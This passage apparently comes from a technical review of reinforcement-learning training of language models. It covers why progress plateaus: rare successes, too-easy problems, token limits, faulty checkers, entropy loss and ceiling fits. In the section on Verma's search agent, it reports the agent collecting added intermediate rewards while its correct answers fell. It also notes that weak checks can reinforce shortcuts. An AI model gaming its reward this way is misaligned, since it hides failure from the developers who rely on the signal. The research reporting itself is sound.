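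Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict take-off before training from a single number. Let $q_i$ be the probability that one attempt at problem $i$ switches tools after two or three failures and then wins. If the run visits each problem $r$ times with groups of $G$ attempts, the expected number of groups with at least one such win is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1 - (1-q_i)^G\big)$$

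The researchers calculated $q_i$ mostly from the model's own probabilities, since an action with a probability of one in 100,000 would almost never turn up in a sample. They then fitted a curve to 400 runs:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D}\big)$$

The take-off odds given earlier, including even odds at about 35 successful groups, come from this curve. It can also be written as $1 - \exp(-0.0032\,D^{1.5})$. The exponent would be 1 if every successful group had the same independent chance of setting off the change, so an exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on each other. Because the curve is still gradual, two runs with the same count often end differently, and a single failed run is weak evidence about whether a recipe works.

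The researchers tested the count by changing one thing at a time, with ten runs in each condition:

| What changed | Conditions | Runs that took off, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Group size, with 102,400 attempts in total | 4, 16, 64, 256 | 9, 9, 3, 1 |
| Visits to each of 400 problems, in groups of 256 | 1, 8 | 1, 10 |
| Visits to each problem, with the same number of groups of 4 | 1, 4, 8, 32, 64 | 6, 6, 8, 10, 10 |
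| Separate runs sharing one budget, each from the starting model | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |

In the last row, a set of runs counts if any of them took off.

Larger groups did worse because a second win in the same group added little. The update formula alone doesn't explain this, because when the advantage is undivided, the total signal from a fixed number of attempts hardly depends on group size. The optimizer, AdamW, might explain the difference because it rescales each step, but counting groups also gave the best predictions when the researchers replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent.

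Repeating the same 400 problems eight times worked because each visit is a new chance of a win. It also used eight times as many attempts, so the third row, which keeps the number of groups the same, is a fairer test of repetition. There the count predicts about six take-offs in every condition, but repetition produced more than that because $D$ uses the starting model's probabilities, which change with practice. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on problems the run had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it had never seen. In runs without repeats, it had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value. Splitting the budget hurt because starting over loses such gains.

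A larger budget let the model discover solutions it had not found within the standard 102,400 attempts. With the hammer in one of 232 decisions, no run left the plateau on the standard budget. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer still, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have a 50% chance of leaving the plateau.

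The threshold depends on the training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. The number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. A lower learning rate or plain gradient descent raised the number of successful groups needed by a factor of two to three, and a strong drift penalty raised it by a factor of about 1.5. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

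Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation also raised the threshold by a factor of about 1.5, which is surprising because division gives a lone success more weight. One possible reason is that it also gives a lone failure more weight. On normal locks, which make up 95% of the locks in this world, an attempt that switches to the hammer usually fails while most others in its group succeed.

### Starting from no successes

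If the starting model never succeeds, the curve gives no chance of take-off. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several proposed remedies for this situation. In their task, the model reads a list of the links in a star-shaped graph, with a starting point at the center and a target at the tip of one branch, and has to write out the path from the center to the target. The hard version has ten branches of ten points each. A model that followed a random branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded.

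Plain training, with groups of five, got nowhere, as expected. Three more elaborate methods failed too:

- VinePPO gives each reasoning step its own credit. It completes the solution several times from before the step and several times from after it, and compares the success rates. Because every completion failed, every difference was zero.
- Progress rewards do the same with a second model writing the completions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that solved 65% and 85% of the hard problems. These gave many steps non-zero credit, but the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helpers' way of solving the problems was too far from the model's own.
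- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, the method puts enormous negative weights on the failures, and the answers again collapsed into repetition. A stronger drift penalty prevented the collapse, but the model still did not learn.

All of these methods worked on a version with three branches of three points, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. So the code was probably sound, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of it themselves. The first method, and the second in its original form, are called dense rewards but aren't really dense, because they compute the credit for a step from later successes. None of the methods gave partial credit for the answer itself, so the experiment does not rule out that this could work.

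What did work was adding easier problems and leaving the algorithm alone. When half of the training problems had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard ones. Two other kinds of easy problem did not help:

- With two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which is no use when there are ten.
- With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and never learned to go back and try another branch.

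In both cases the training reward settled near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds worked, so practitioners don't need to know in advance which problems will help.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained the 65% helper only on problems with five branches of five points, and it solved most of the hard problems without training on any of them. The first successes on the hard problems can therefore come entirely from transfer, which is consistent with the narrower version of the necessity claim.

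In a blog post about the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add that imitating a stronger model's successful solutions before reinforcement learning also helped. They stress that they tested only graph search.

### Partial credit and a sudden rise

Programming tasks offer a different way to get past a zero success rate, because a program that fails some of its tests can still earn credit for the ones it passes. *RL Grokking Recipe* used this partial credit on a task built from Manufactoria, an old Flash game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a new, small programming language so that no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of problems, called HAS, the model must write a factory that accepts every tape containing a given color sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test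 problems in 128 attempts each.

The 12,800 consecutive failures are strong evidence of a zero success rate but not proof, since an average rate of 0.02% would produce such a streak about 8% of the time. In training, rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

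Using the two rewards one after the other worked. In this run, described earlier from *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model plateaued for about 450 steps and then reached nearly 100%. The name "grokking" comes from earlier work on small networks that memorize their training examples and then, much later, suddenly generalize.

The flat curve during that plateau is compatible with a model that hardly ever succeeded and with one that had many successes but learned from them slowly. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps come to about 346,000 attempts. Success rates of 0.01% and 0.5% are both below the reported 1%, but the first would give about 35 successes over the plateau and the second about 1,700.

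Two methods shortened the plateau, but each had a drawback. Adding stored successes to later groups made the sudden rise come earlier but slowed the climb that followed. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer also made the rise come earlier, but it made training less stable. On PREPEND, a harder task family, even the warm-up failed. Partial credit rose a little and then leveled off, and no program ever passed all its tests.

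The researchers also replaced the warm-up with easier problems, and the choice of problems mattered, as it had in graph search. After some basic families, one model trained on REGEX problems, which ask for tapes matching a color pattern. Another trained on COMPR problems, which treat the colors as binary digits and compare numbers. The two families are about equally difficult, but the model trained on REGEX later solved nearly all of HAS, which also depends on recognizing patterns, while the model trained on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate.

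To see how far a learned skill carries over, the researchers used another task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating shapes. They trained on six basic families, and after a long plateau the pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. Transfer then depended on how the test problems differed:

| Test problems | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level | 70–85% |
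| Easy level | 50–75% |
| Medium level | 15–50% |
| Hard level | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a new approach, such as perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

The success rate on the combinations was close to zero before training, so the gain on them is large. The researchers point out that a programmer can combine two simulated features by merging their code, while combining two mathematical strategies is usually harder. The starting model could also solve some of the basic bouncing problems, so this experiment needed no warm-up. The transfer figures therefore do not show how far a skill carries over when the model starts with no successes.

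The plateau and sudden rise also appeared with a second model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS, and with the original model on REGEX. On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued too long.

### When successes are luck

A model can reach a correct final answer without using the skill that the problem is meant to train. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how much this matters in *Select and Improve*, where they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic on 11 disguised symbols. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations on a known symbol, which suits working forward through the operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting symbol, which suits working backward.

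The researchers first fine-tuned models on worked solutions with two to five operations, using forward solutions, backward solutions or both. They then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The model trained on both methods rose from 47% to 96%, mainly because it quickly learned which method fits which problem. The forward-only model stayed at 11% on the problems with an unknown start, and the backward-only model stayed at 12% on the others.

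Guessing among 11 symbols succeeds 9% of the time, and the model succeeded 11% of the time, so most of these successes were probably guesses. At that rate, about six in ten groups of eight contain a success, which gives hundreds of such groups over at least 500 training steps. In the puzzle world, about 35 were enough for an even chance of learning. Here the model learned nothing from hundreds, because its successes did not come from a method that could work reliably.

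*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a very simple one-layer transformer. The model starts somewhere on one of two chains of linked points and must reach the end of that chain. If enough training examples start close to the end, the model learns to follow the links one by one, and this also works on longer chains. If no examples start close to the end, its behavior hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A model that jumped between points at random would still finish on the right chain about half the time, but almost none of these successes would come from following the links.

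Lucky successes do less harm when the model can also use a reliable method. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to tell whether a list of 50 bits has even or odd parity. A quarter of the training examples worked through the list bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write a long, correct solution about a quarter of the time and to guess otherwise. Their most likely output was a guess, so they did no better than chance by the usual measure, which scores only that output. A short period of reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%.

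Long solutions take over quickly because they are always right, while guesses are right half the time. If the model retrains only on its successes, it keeps all the long solutions and half of the guesses, so the odds of a long solution double in each round. If one in four attempts is a long solution at the start, long solutions become the majority after two rounds. If one in a million is, this takes about 20 rounds, provided that each round has enough attempts to include some long solutions.

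Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically as long examples become rarer, and the method works if their share is not exponentially small in the number of bits. In their experiments, reinforcement learning could still fail if it began too early in the first stage of training.

### Problems at the edge of the model's ability

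Easier problems have to be hard enough to exercise the missing skill but easy enough for the model to solve sometimes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for this middle range in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems that need two to ten arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, with 200,000 samples each, and measured pass@128, counting an answer only if every step was right to exclude lucky answers.

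On problems of the kind the model had already learned, training improved pass@1 but never pass@128. The clearest gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could solve in some of 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Training on it raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Problems with 7 to 10 operations were too easy to have this effect, and problems with 17 to 20 were too hard.

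The edge probably depends on the budget. All four ranges received the same number of samples, and in the puzzle world a skill beyond the edge at one budget could be learned with four or eight times that budget. The ranges also differ in familiarity as well as success rate, since problems with 11 to 14 operations are closer to what the model already knows. The experiment shows that the choice of problems caused the difference, but it cannot separate the effect of success rate from that of familiarity.

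Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same disadvantage of training on easy problems. Further training on problems with two to five operations lowered the backward-only model's score on longer problems from 25% to 18%. Training on the longer problems raised it to 51%, and nearly all the gain came from problems suited to the backward method.

Huang and colleagues cite the edge-of-competence study as their starting point, but note that real training sets mix many levels of difficulty. Their theory covers such mixed sets.

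Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the starting model knew about a new setting. The models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but saw another kind, such as a school instead of a zoo, only in problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story at every level of difficulty. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data, the skill did not transfer to it. At 1%, it transferred even for problems with 20 operations, though 1% of the ten billion training tokens is still about 100 million tokens.

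It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can combine two known skills without examples of the combination. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had a model solve chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if fine-tuning had included only single problems. They note that this conflicts with a study by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model did learn to combine skills it knew only separately.

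### Why the thresholds may not carry over

These experiments give good evidence about causes, because the researchers set the rarity of the skill, the training problems and the budget themselves. Their exact numbers are less likely to hold in other settings. Changing the learning rate alone shifted the figure of 35 successful groups two- to threefold, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not predict the thresholds for lower learning rates or new model sizes from their other settings.

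The count also requires knowing which successes matter. In the puzzle world, they are the ones in which the model picks up the hammer at the right time. In mathematics, a correct solution may run to thousands of tokens, and nobody can say beforehand which part uses the skill the model lacks. A count of every correct answer would include guesses like those in the 11-symbol arithmetic.

A longer solution also contains more parts that are irrelevant to its success, and GRPO rewards them all equally, so a large model might need more successes than a model playing a seven-move game. But a large model has many related skills that a success could build on, so it might need fewer. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

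The all-or-nothing pattern may be even more specific to the puzzle world, where every rule depends on the same habit. A set of competition problems requires many different skills. If the model learned each skill suddenly but at a different time, its average score would still rise gradually.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried their puzzles on four public versions of a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, from different stages of training. On single decisions it behaved much like the small models. The final version switched tools after one failure 95% of the time when its preference for the usual tool was weak, and 74% when it was strong. But it won only 60% of complete games under normal rules, and nearly all its losses came from replies that were not valid moves. The researchers therefore could not run reinforcement learning on it, so the count of successful groups remains untested on a large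 pre-trained model.

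## What training logs show about why progress stops

In ordinary training runs, nobody controls how rare a skill is, so developers have to work out from the logs why a run has leveled off. They have found several causes, including a shortage of successes, but more successes would fix few of the others.

In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a small reasoning model at the company Zyphra with about 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and code. When learning leveled off, they could usually trace it to one of three causes: the problems were too easy, the problems were effectively impossible within the allowed attempts, or a faulty check or dataset made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. Only the second cause involves a shortage of successes. The team did not test the causes separately, so their list does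 not show how much each one contributed.

### A shortage of successes

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints to see whether all-failure groups were linked to weak performance. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of problems on which every attempt failed and each version's test score divided by the higher of the two scores. The correlation was −0.86, so a larger share of unsolved problems went with a lower relative score.

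This does not show that the unsolved problems caused the lower scores. A better model solves more problems, so the influence could run the other way, or whatever made one version of GRPO stronger could have affected both. The scaling could also inflate the correlation, because the leading version always gets a relative score of exactly 1. If the same version leads throughout, the points form two clusters, which can produce a strong correlation even if unsolved problems and scores are unrelated within each run.

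A better test is to reduce the number of unsolved problems and see whether scores rise. Zhang, Han and colleagues' training method, AERO, comes close. It divides half of its attempts equally among all problems and uses the other half on problems that have no success yet, stopping at the first success. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of unsolved problems fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, but the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 24.4% to 17.8% and the score rose from 46.9% to 48.0%, which is borderline evidence of a real gain.

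The gain was clearer on programming tasks, from 23.8% to 26.4%. But AERO also discards many failed attempts and assigns silent groups a small nonzero advantage, so the extra successes may not explain this gain. The method's most certain benefit is that it halves the compute used for training.

### Problems the model already solves

Silent groups are often a sign that the problems are too easy. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training sets and sampled eight attempts at each from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. About 88% of the problems gave silent groups. The model failed every attempt on only 6.3% of the problems and solved about 81% every time, so more successes would add nothing on those it always solved.

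Training only on problems with mixed results, where some attempts succeed and others fail, worked better than training on everything. In a controlled comparison, a model improved more when trained on 862 such problems than on the full set of 6,922 from which Lu and colleagues had selected them. In longer runs, training on the full collection raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 62.3%, while training on a filtered part raised it to 67.0%.

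Filtering throws away the hard problems, though, and cannot supply new ones. Lu and colleagues therefore had stronger models break each hard problem into simpler ones, write harder variants of those, and combine them into new problems that gpt-oss-120b solved some of the time. Training on the new problems raised the score to 69.8%.

A training set that suits a model at the start can become too easy as the model improves, so Zyphra adjusted the difficulty during training. In one stage, the model trained on 400 types of automatically generated puzzles. A puzzle type became harder when the model solved more than 70% of a group and easier when it solved none. Between stages, the team removed problems that were too easy for the current model.

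### Attempts cut off by the token limit

Training runs limit the length of each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. Lu and colleagues measured how much this affects how hard problems appear. They tested gpt-oss-120b on a subset of problems that excluded those a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, solved every time. It failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of these problems with a limit of 16K tokens, but on only 10.6% with a limit of 64K.

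About two-thirds of the apparent shortage of successes disappeared without any training. Raising the limit, rather than training a new skill, may be what is needed to end a plateau on such problems. The limit also affects what a model learns during training, because the model can raise its score by learning to finish in time.

Even with a fixed token limit, eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times at 16K tokens and had the same model try each one eight more times. It solved 9.5% of them at least once. After training on new problems built from hard ones, it solved 25.0%. Training therefore added 15.5 percentage points, and the rest of the apparent gain came from sampling again.

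Ignoring cut-off answers during training can itself cause a plateau. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that used a commonly recommended setting to ignore every attempt that reached the length limit. Many of the model's sound attempts were long, so the setting discarded most of the batch. Too few attempts remained in each group to differ from one another, and learning stalled. The remedy was to raise the limit or turn the setting off.

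### Faulty checks and numerical errors

Errors in the automatic checker do more damage as the model improves. Suppose the checker rejects 2% of correct answers. When the model is right half the time, only about 2% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, but when it is right 98% of the time, about half are. The training signal then comes largely from the checker's mistakes, which fits Washbourne and colleagues' observation that small errors can make learning level off near the top of a benchmark.

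Checks can also accept answers they should reject, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. Each of these successes reinforces the shortcut, so more of them do more harm. As a partial safeguard, Zyphra gave no reward to attempts containing highly repetitive text, even if the final answer was correct.

The software that runs the training can also introduce errors. One program usually generates the attempts and another calculates the updates, and rounding differences can make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. Washbourne and colleagues found that these differences tend to cause slow learning, instability or plateaus rather than immediate collapse. Their model was especially sensitive because it sends each token through one of several subnetworks, called experts, and a small rounding difference can change which expert is used. Recording which experts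 were used during generation and reusing them for the update made training much more stable.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that calculating the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter model at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 52% to 61%, while the model, problems and reward stayed the same.

### Loss of variety

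Training makes a model more certain of its next token. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when the model always picks the same one. For a next-token distribution $\pi$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $v$, and the usual measure averages $H$ over the positions in the model's answers.

In 2025, Cui and colleagues argued in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that training trades entropy for performance. Across their runs, the score $R$ closely followed

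$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each setting. Once entropy reaches zero, the score can rise no further than $b - a$. Cui and colleagues proposed restricting the updates on the small share of tokens responsible for most of the fall in entropy.

The explanation is plausible, because a model without variety writes the same answer every time and none of its groups gives a training signal. But the fit, like the correlation for unsolved problems, does not establish causation. A model's answers should vary less once it has learned to solve a problem, so falling entropy can be a result of progress as well as a limit on it.

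Later evidence is mixed. Washbourne and colleagues found that pass@k stayed stable or even rose during training, except where it was already near its maximum, which does not fit the idea that reinforcement learning only uses up the starting model's variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared the methods used in 16 answers per question before and after training. The average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the starting model's 16. Some of those methods were probably too rare to appear in the first sample. Still, a model can lose variety on each question while using some methods more often than before.

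Raising entropy does not by itself end a plateau, because a model that picks its tokens almost at random produces varied answers but few correct ones. In Verma's work on a search agent, entropy collapsed by step 30 in one run and exploded in two later versions.

### Rewards that do not teach the intermediate steps

Verma's search agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a collection of texts. At first, its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Its score rose until about step 2,000, then leveled off below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent.

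The agent's successes did not reliably teach it to search. It often answered from memory, and when the answer was right, the reward reinforced that habit. Giving partial credit for partly correct answers and discarding silent groups raised the plateau somewhat, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched. Similarly, in the puzzle world, successes with the key strengthened the habit that kept the hammer rare.

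A low turn limit caused part of the plateau, because the agent had too few turns to answer questions that needed several searches. After Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. Training continued during that run, so some of the gain may have come from further learning.

Verma rewarded the intermediate steps directly, adding rewards for using the retrieved texts and penalties for unnecessary or badly formed searches. The agent learned to collect the extra rewards without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the formula so that the added rewards and penalties counted only to the extent that the answer was correct.

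### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

A run's score can flatten because it is close to the best its recipe can achieve, or because further gains need much more computing power. The S-shaped curve introduced earlier uses separate parameters for these two possibilities. $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ determine how quickly the score approaches it.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted the curve to scores on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, testing models every 100 steps with 16 attempts at each problem. It left out the earliest part of training because including it made the fits less stable. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours.

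Several changes raised the fitted ceiling:

- a larger model
- a limit of 32K tokens instead of 14K, although this slowed early progress
- more problems in each training step
- a different rule for limiting the size of updates
- leaving silent groups out of the update and dropping problems once the model solved at least 90% of attempts

Other changes, such as running generation and training in parallel with less idle time, mainly affected speed. On these ordinary mathematics problems, raising the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of attempts fixed had almost no effect on the ceiling or speed.

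Whether a change raises the ceiling or only affects training speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Higher numerical precision, which had added nine points to the original recipe, made little difference to the combined one. Ceilings also varied by about two percentage points between repeated runs, so smaller differences mean little.

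*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sorts the options similarly. It lists training data, the quality of the check, the length limit and model architecture among the factors that can change the performance ceiling. It lists the update rule, the number of attempts and the order of problems among those that more directly affect speed. Its placement of the update rule conflicts with the single-change experiments, in which changing that rule changed the ceiling substantially.

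Estimating a ceiling from a short run is difficult for a mathematical reason. While the compute $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the curve is approximately

$$R(C) - R_0 \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Early in training, a run that will improve slowly but eventually gain more can look nearly the same as one that will level off sooner at a smaller gain. Suppose $B$ is 1 and one run will eventually gain 20 points, half of them by 10,000 hours, while another will eventually gain 40 points, half of them by 20,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, the first has gained 1.8 points and the second 1.9. After 100,000 hours, the first has gained 18 points and the second 33.

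*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids estimating the ceiling for this reason and fits a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs were continued to step 350, the one trained on mathematics alone kept rising along the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off.

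*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of theorem proving, found that its fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when the researchers removed some of the data. This shows that the fit is stable, but not that the run would ever reach that ceiling. A fitted curve also cannot predict a sudden rise. In the factory-programming task described earlier, a curve fitted to the 450 flat steps would have put the ceiling near zero, shortly before the model learned to solve nearly everything.

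### Different runs improve many of the same problems

If progress on hard problems depended mainly on lucky early successes, independent runs would improve different problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested how much the improvements overlapped across 18 trained versions of two small models, most of them public and from different research groups. It measured how much each run raised the success rate on competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

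Runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems. Duan used the agreement between runs to estimate the highest correlation any prediction could have with the runs' average gain on each problem. This limit was about 0.9 for both starting models, so the average gain is highly repeatable.

Individual runs are much less predictable. The shared pattern accounted for 28% of the variation in gains within a single run for one starting model and 36% for the other. Sampling error accounted for another 5% to 7%. The rest was specific to the run. Luck may explain some of it, but the runs also used different training data and algorithms.

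The rarity of successes at the start explains little of the shared pattern, since the starting success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 with the average gain for one model and 0.29 for the other. The possibility that some problems are easier to improve for every model does not fully explain it either, because the average gains of the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25. Something about how a particular model approaches a particular problem also affects whether training helps.

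The gains of one trained model predicted those of a new run from the same starting model better than either the starting success rate or a combination of all the other measures available before training. Duan excluded problems that the starting model never solved, so the results do not show whether runs also agree on those.

### Measurements that separate the causes

The average score can look the same whatever the cause of a plateau. The most useful first step is to count all-failure and all-success groups separately, because a single figure for silent groups mixes problems that are too hard with problems that are too easy. Further measurements can then narrow down the cause:

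| Possible cause | What to measure | Would more successes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few successes | Success rate on all-failure problems over hundreds of new attempts | Possibly |
| Problems already solved | Share of all-success groups | No, the model needs harder problems |
| Token or turn limit too low | Share of attempts cut off, and success rate with a higher limit | Perhaps, but raising the limit is more direct |
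| Faulty check or shortcut | A careful review of answers marked right and wrong | No, false successes make it worse |
| Numerical mismatch | Token probabilities from the generating and training programs for the same text | No |
| Loss of variety | Entropy, pass@k and number of different methods over time | Yes, if they use methods the model has stopped trying |
| Reward misses intermediate steps | How often the model uses the intended steps, alongside held-out accuracy | Only if the successes use those steps |
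| Slow progress mistaken for a plateau | Score against the logarithm of compute in a longer run | Not needed to restart progress |

Progress can stop for several reasons at once, as it did in Verma's search agent, so a measurement that suggests one cause doesn't rule out the others. Researchers can test a suspected cause by restarting training from a checkpoint with one change, such as a higher token limit, and comparing the result with an unchanged restart from the same checkpoint. Each version needs several runs, because runs in the puzzle world often ended differently even when they had the same expected number of successful groups.

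## Training on more of the model's own successes

If a model has plateaued because it rarely succeeds on hard problems, training on more of those successes should help it improve again. Researchers have tried to supply them without outside help by having the model attempt hard problems more times, by replay (storing successes and training on them again), and by leaving easier problems out of the training set.

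Extra attempts at hard problems use computing power, and a run that makes more attempts in total might do better for that reason alone. A fair comparison keeps the total fixed by taking attempts away from easier problems, which lowers the overall number of successes. Moving one attempt from a problem with a 50% success rate to one with a 1% rate loses 0.5 expected successes and gains 0.01. The shift helps only if a rare success improves the model as much as many common ones do.

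### Hard questions that stay unsolved

A rising average can hide a lack of progress on the hardest problems. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) examined a mathematics training run on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and split the 30 AIME 2025 test questions by difficulty. Questions that the starting model failed in all 32 attempts counted as hard. The rest were divided equally into medium and easy questions, with average success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%.

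Most of the improvement came from the easy questions, which the model went from solving sometimes to solving most of the time. For most of the hard questions, the model still failed all 32 attempts at the end of training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

These were test questions, so the result is about transfer. Training on successes from the training problems did little to improve the model's performance on hard test questions. The result does not show whether training on successes at those hard questions would have helped.

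The pattern also does not prove that training neglects hard questions, because multiplying the odds of success by the same factor on every question would look much like the Matthew effect. If that factor were 7.4, a success rate of 22.7% would rise to 68%, and one of 3.8% to 23%, but one of 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%. At that rate, the model would still have a 79% chance of failing a question 32 times in a row.

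If the odds of success are rising on every question, longer training will eventually improve results on the hard questions too, but it may make things worse if learning easier problems interferes with learning hard ones, as Nguyen, La and colleagues describe. Thirty-two attempts per question are too few to distinguish these cases, but several thousand could be enough.

Verma faced this decision after a run in which the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed, and Verma canceled a planned longer run. That may have been the right choice, but Verma acknowledges that the evidence was weak. If the starting model's success rate on each of the ten problems had been 0.01%, and training had raised the odds of success 7.4-fold, the trained model would still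 have had about a 62% chance of solving none of them.

Some questions may also look hard because the model reaches the token limit before finishing its answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, credits much of the improvement in the later version of this run, which Noukhovitch studied, to changes that included raising the answer limit from 12K to 16K tokens. *POPE* reduces this problem by allowing attempts of up to 32K tokens before it labels a question as hard.

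### Persisting with a problem

Noukhovitch's remedy, Never Give Up, has the model keep attempting hard problems instead of moving on. The case for this is that an ordinary run rarely returns to the same problem. With 10,000 problems in the training set and 64 in each step, a run returns to each problem about every 156 steps. If the model makes 16 attempts per visit and its success rate is 0.1%, the first success takes 63 visits on average, or nearly 10,000 steps. A run that kept the problem in every batch would need about 63 steps.

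*RL Grokking Recipe* similarly argues that each of its hard programming problems could need hundreds or even thousands of training steps, but that a run on a large mixed collection is unlikely to repeatedly sample and solve any one of them.

Persistence brings the successes on a problem closer together, which leaves less time for updates on other problems to undo what the model has learned. Repeating problems helped in the puzzle world when the number of attempts was held equal, which provides some support for this. Persistence does not reduce the number of attempts needed for the first success, which averages 1,000 under either schedule at a success rate of 0.1%.

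AERO, described earlier, had less encouraging results. Its extra attempts at unsolved mathematics problems reduced the number left unsolved but raised benchmark scores only slightly.

A method that waits for a success has some problems of its own:

- Old attempts: If a success arrives after 63 steps, the earliest failures came from a noticeably different version of the model. Noukhovitch treats this staleness as a practical difficulty for Never Give Up in systems that generate attempts and update the model in parallel.
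- Impossible problems: If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, no correct solution will ever earn a reward. Persistent sampling will waste attempts on that problem until some limit stops it.
- Misleading success rates: If a run stops at the first success, the share of successes in the group overstates the success rate $p$. On average, this share is $-p \ln p/(1-p)$, or 4.7% for a true success rate of 1%. A training schedule that relied on it would take the problem for a much easier one.

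### Shifting attempts toward hard problems

A run can adjust the number of attempts at each problem to its difficulty instead of waiting for a success. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) introduces Difficulty Adaptive Rollout Sampling (DARS), which adds attempts at hard problems in several stages.

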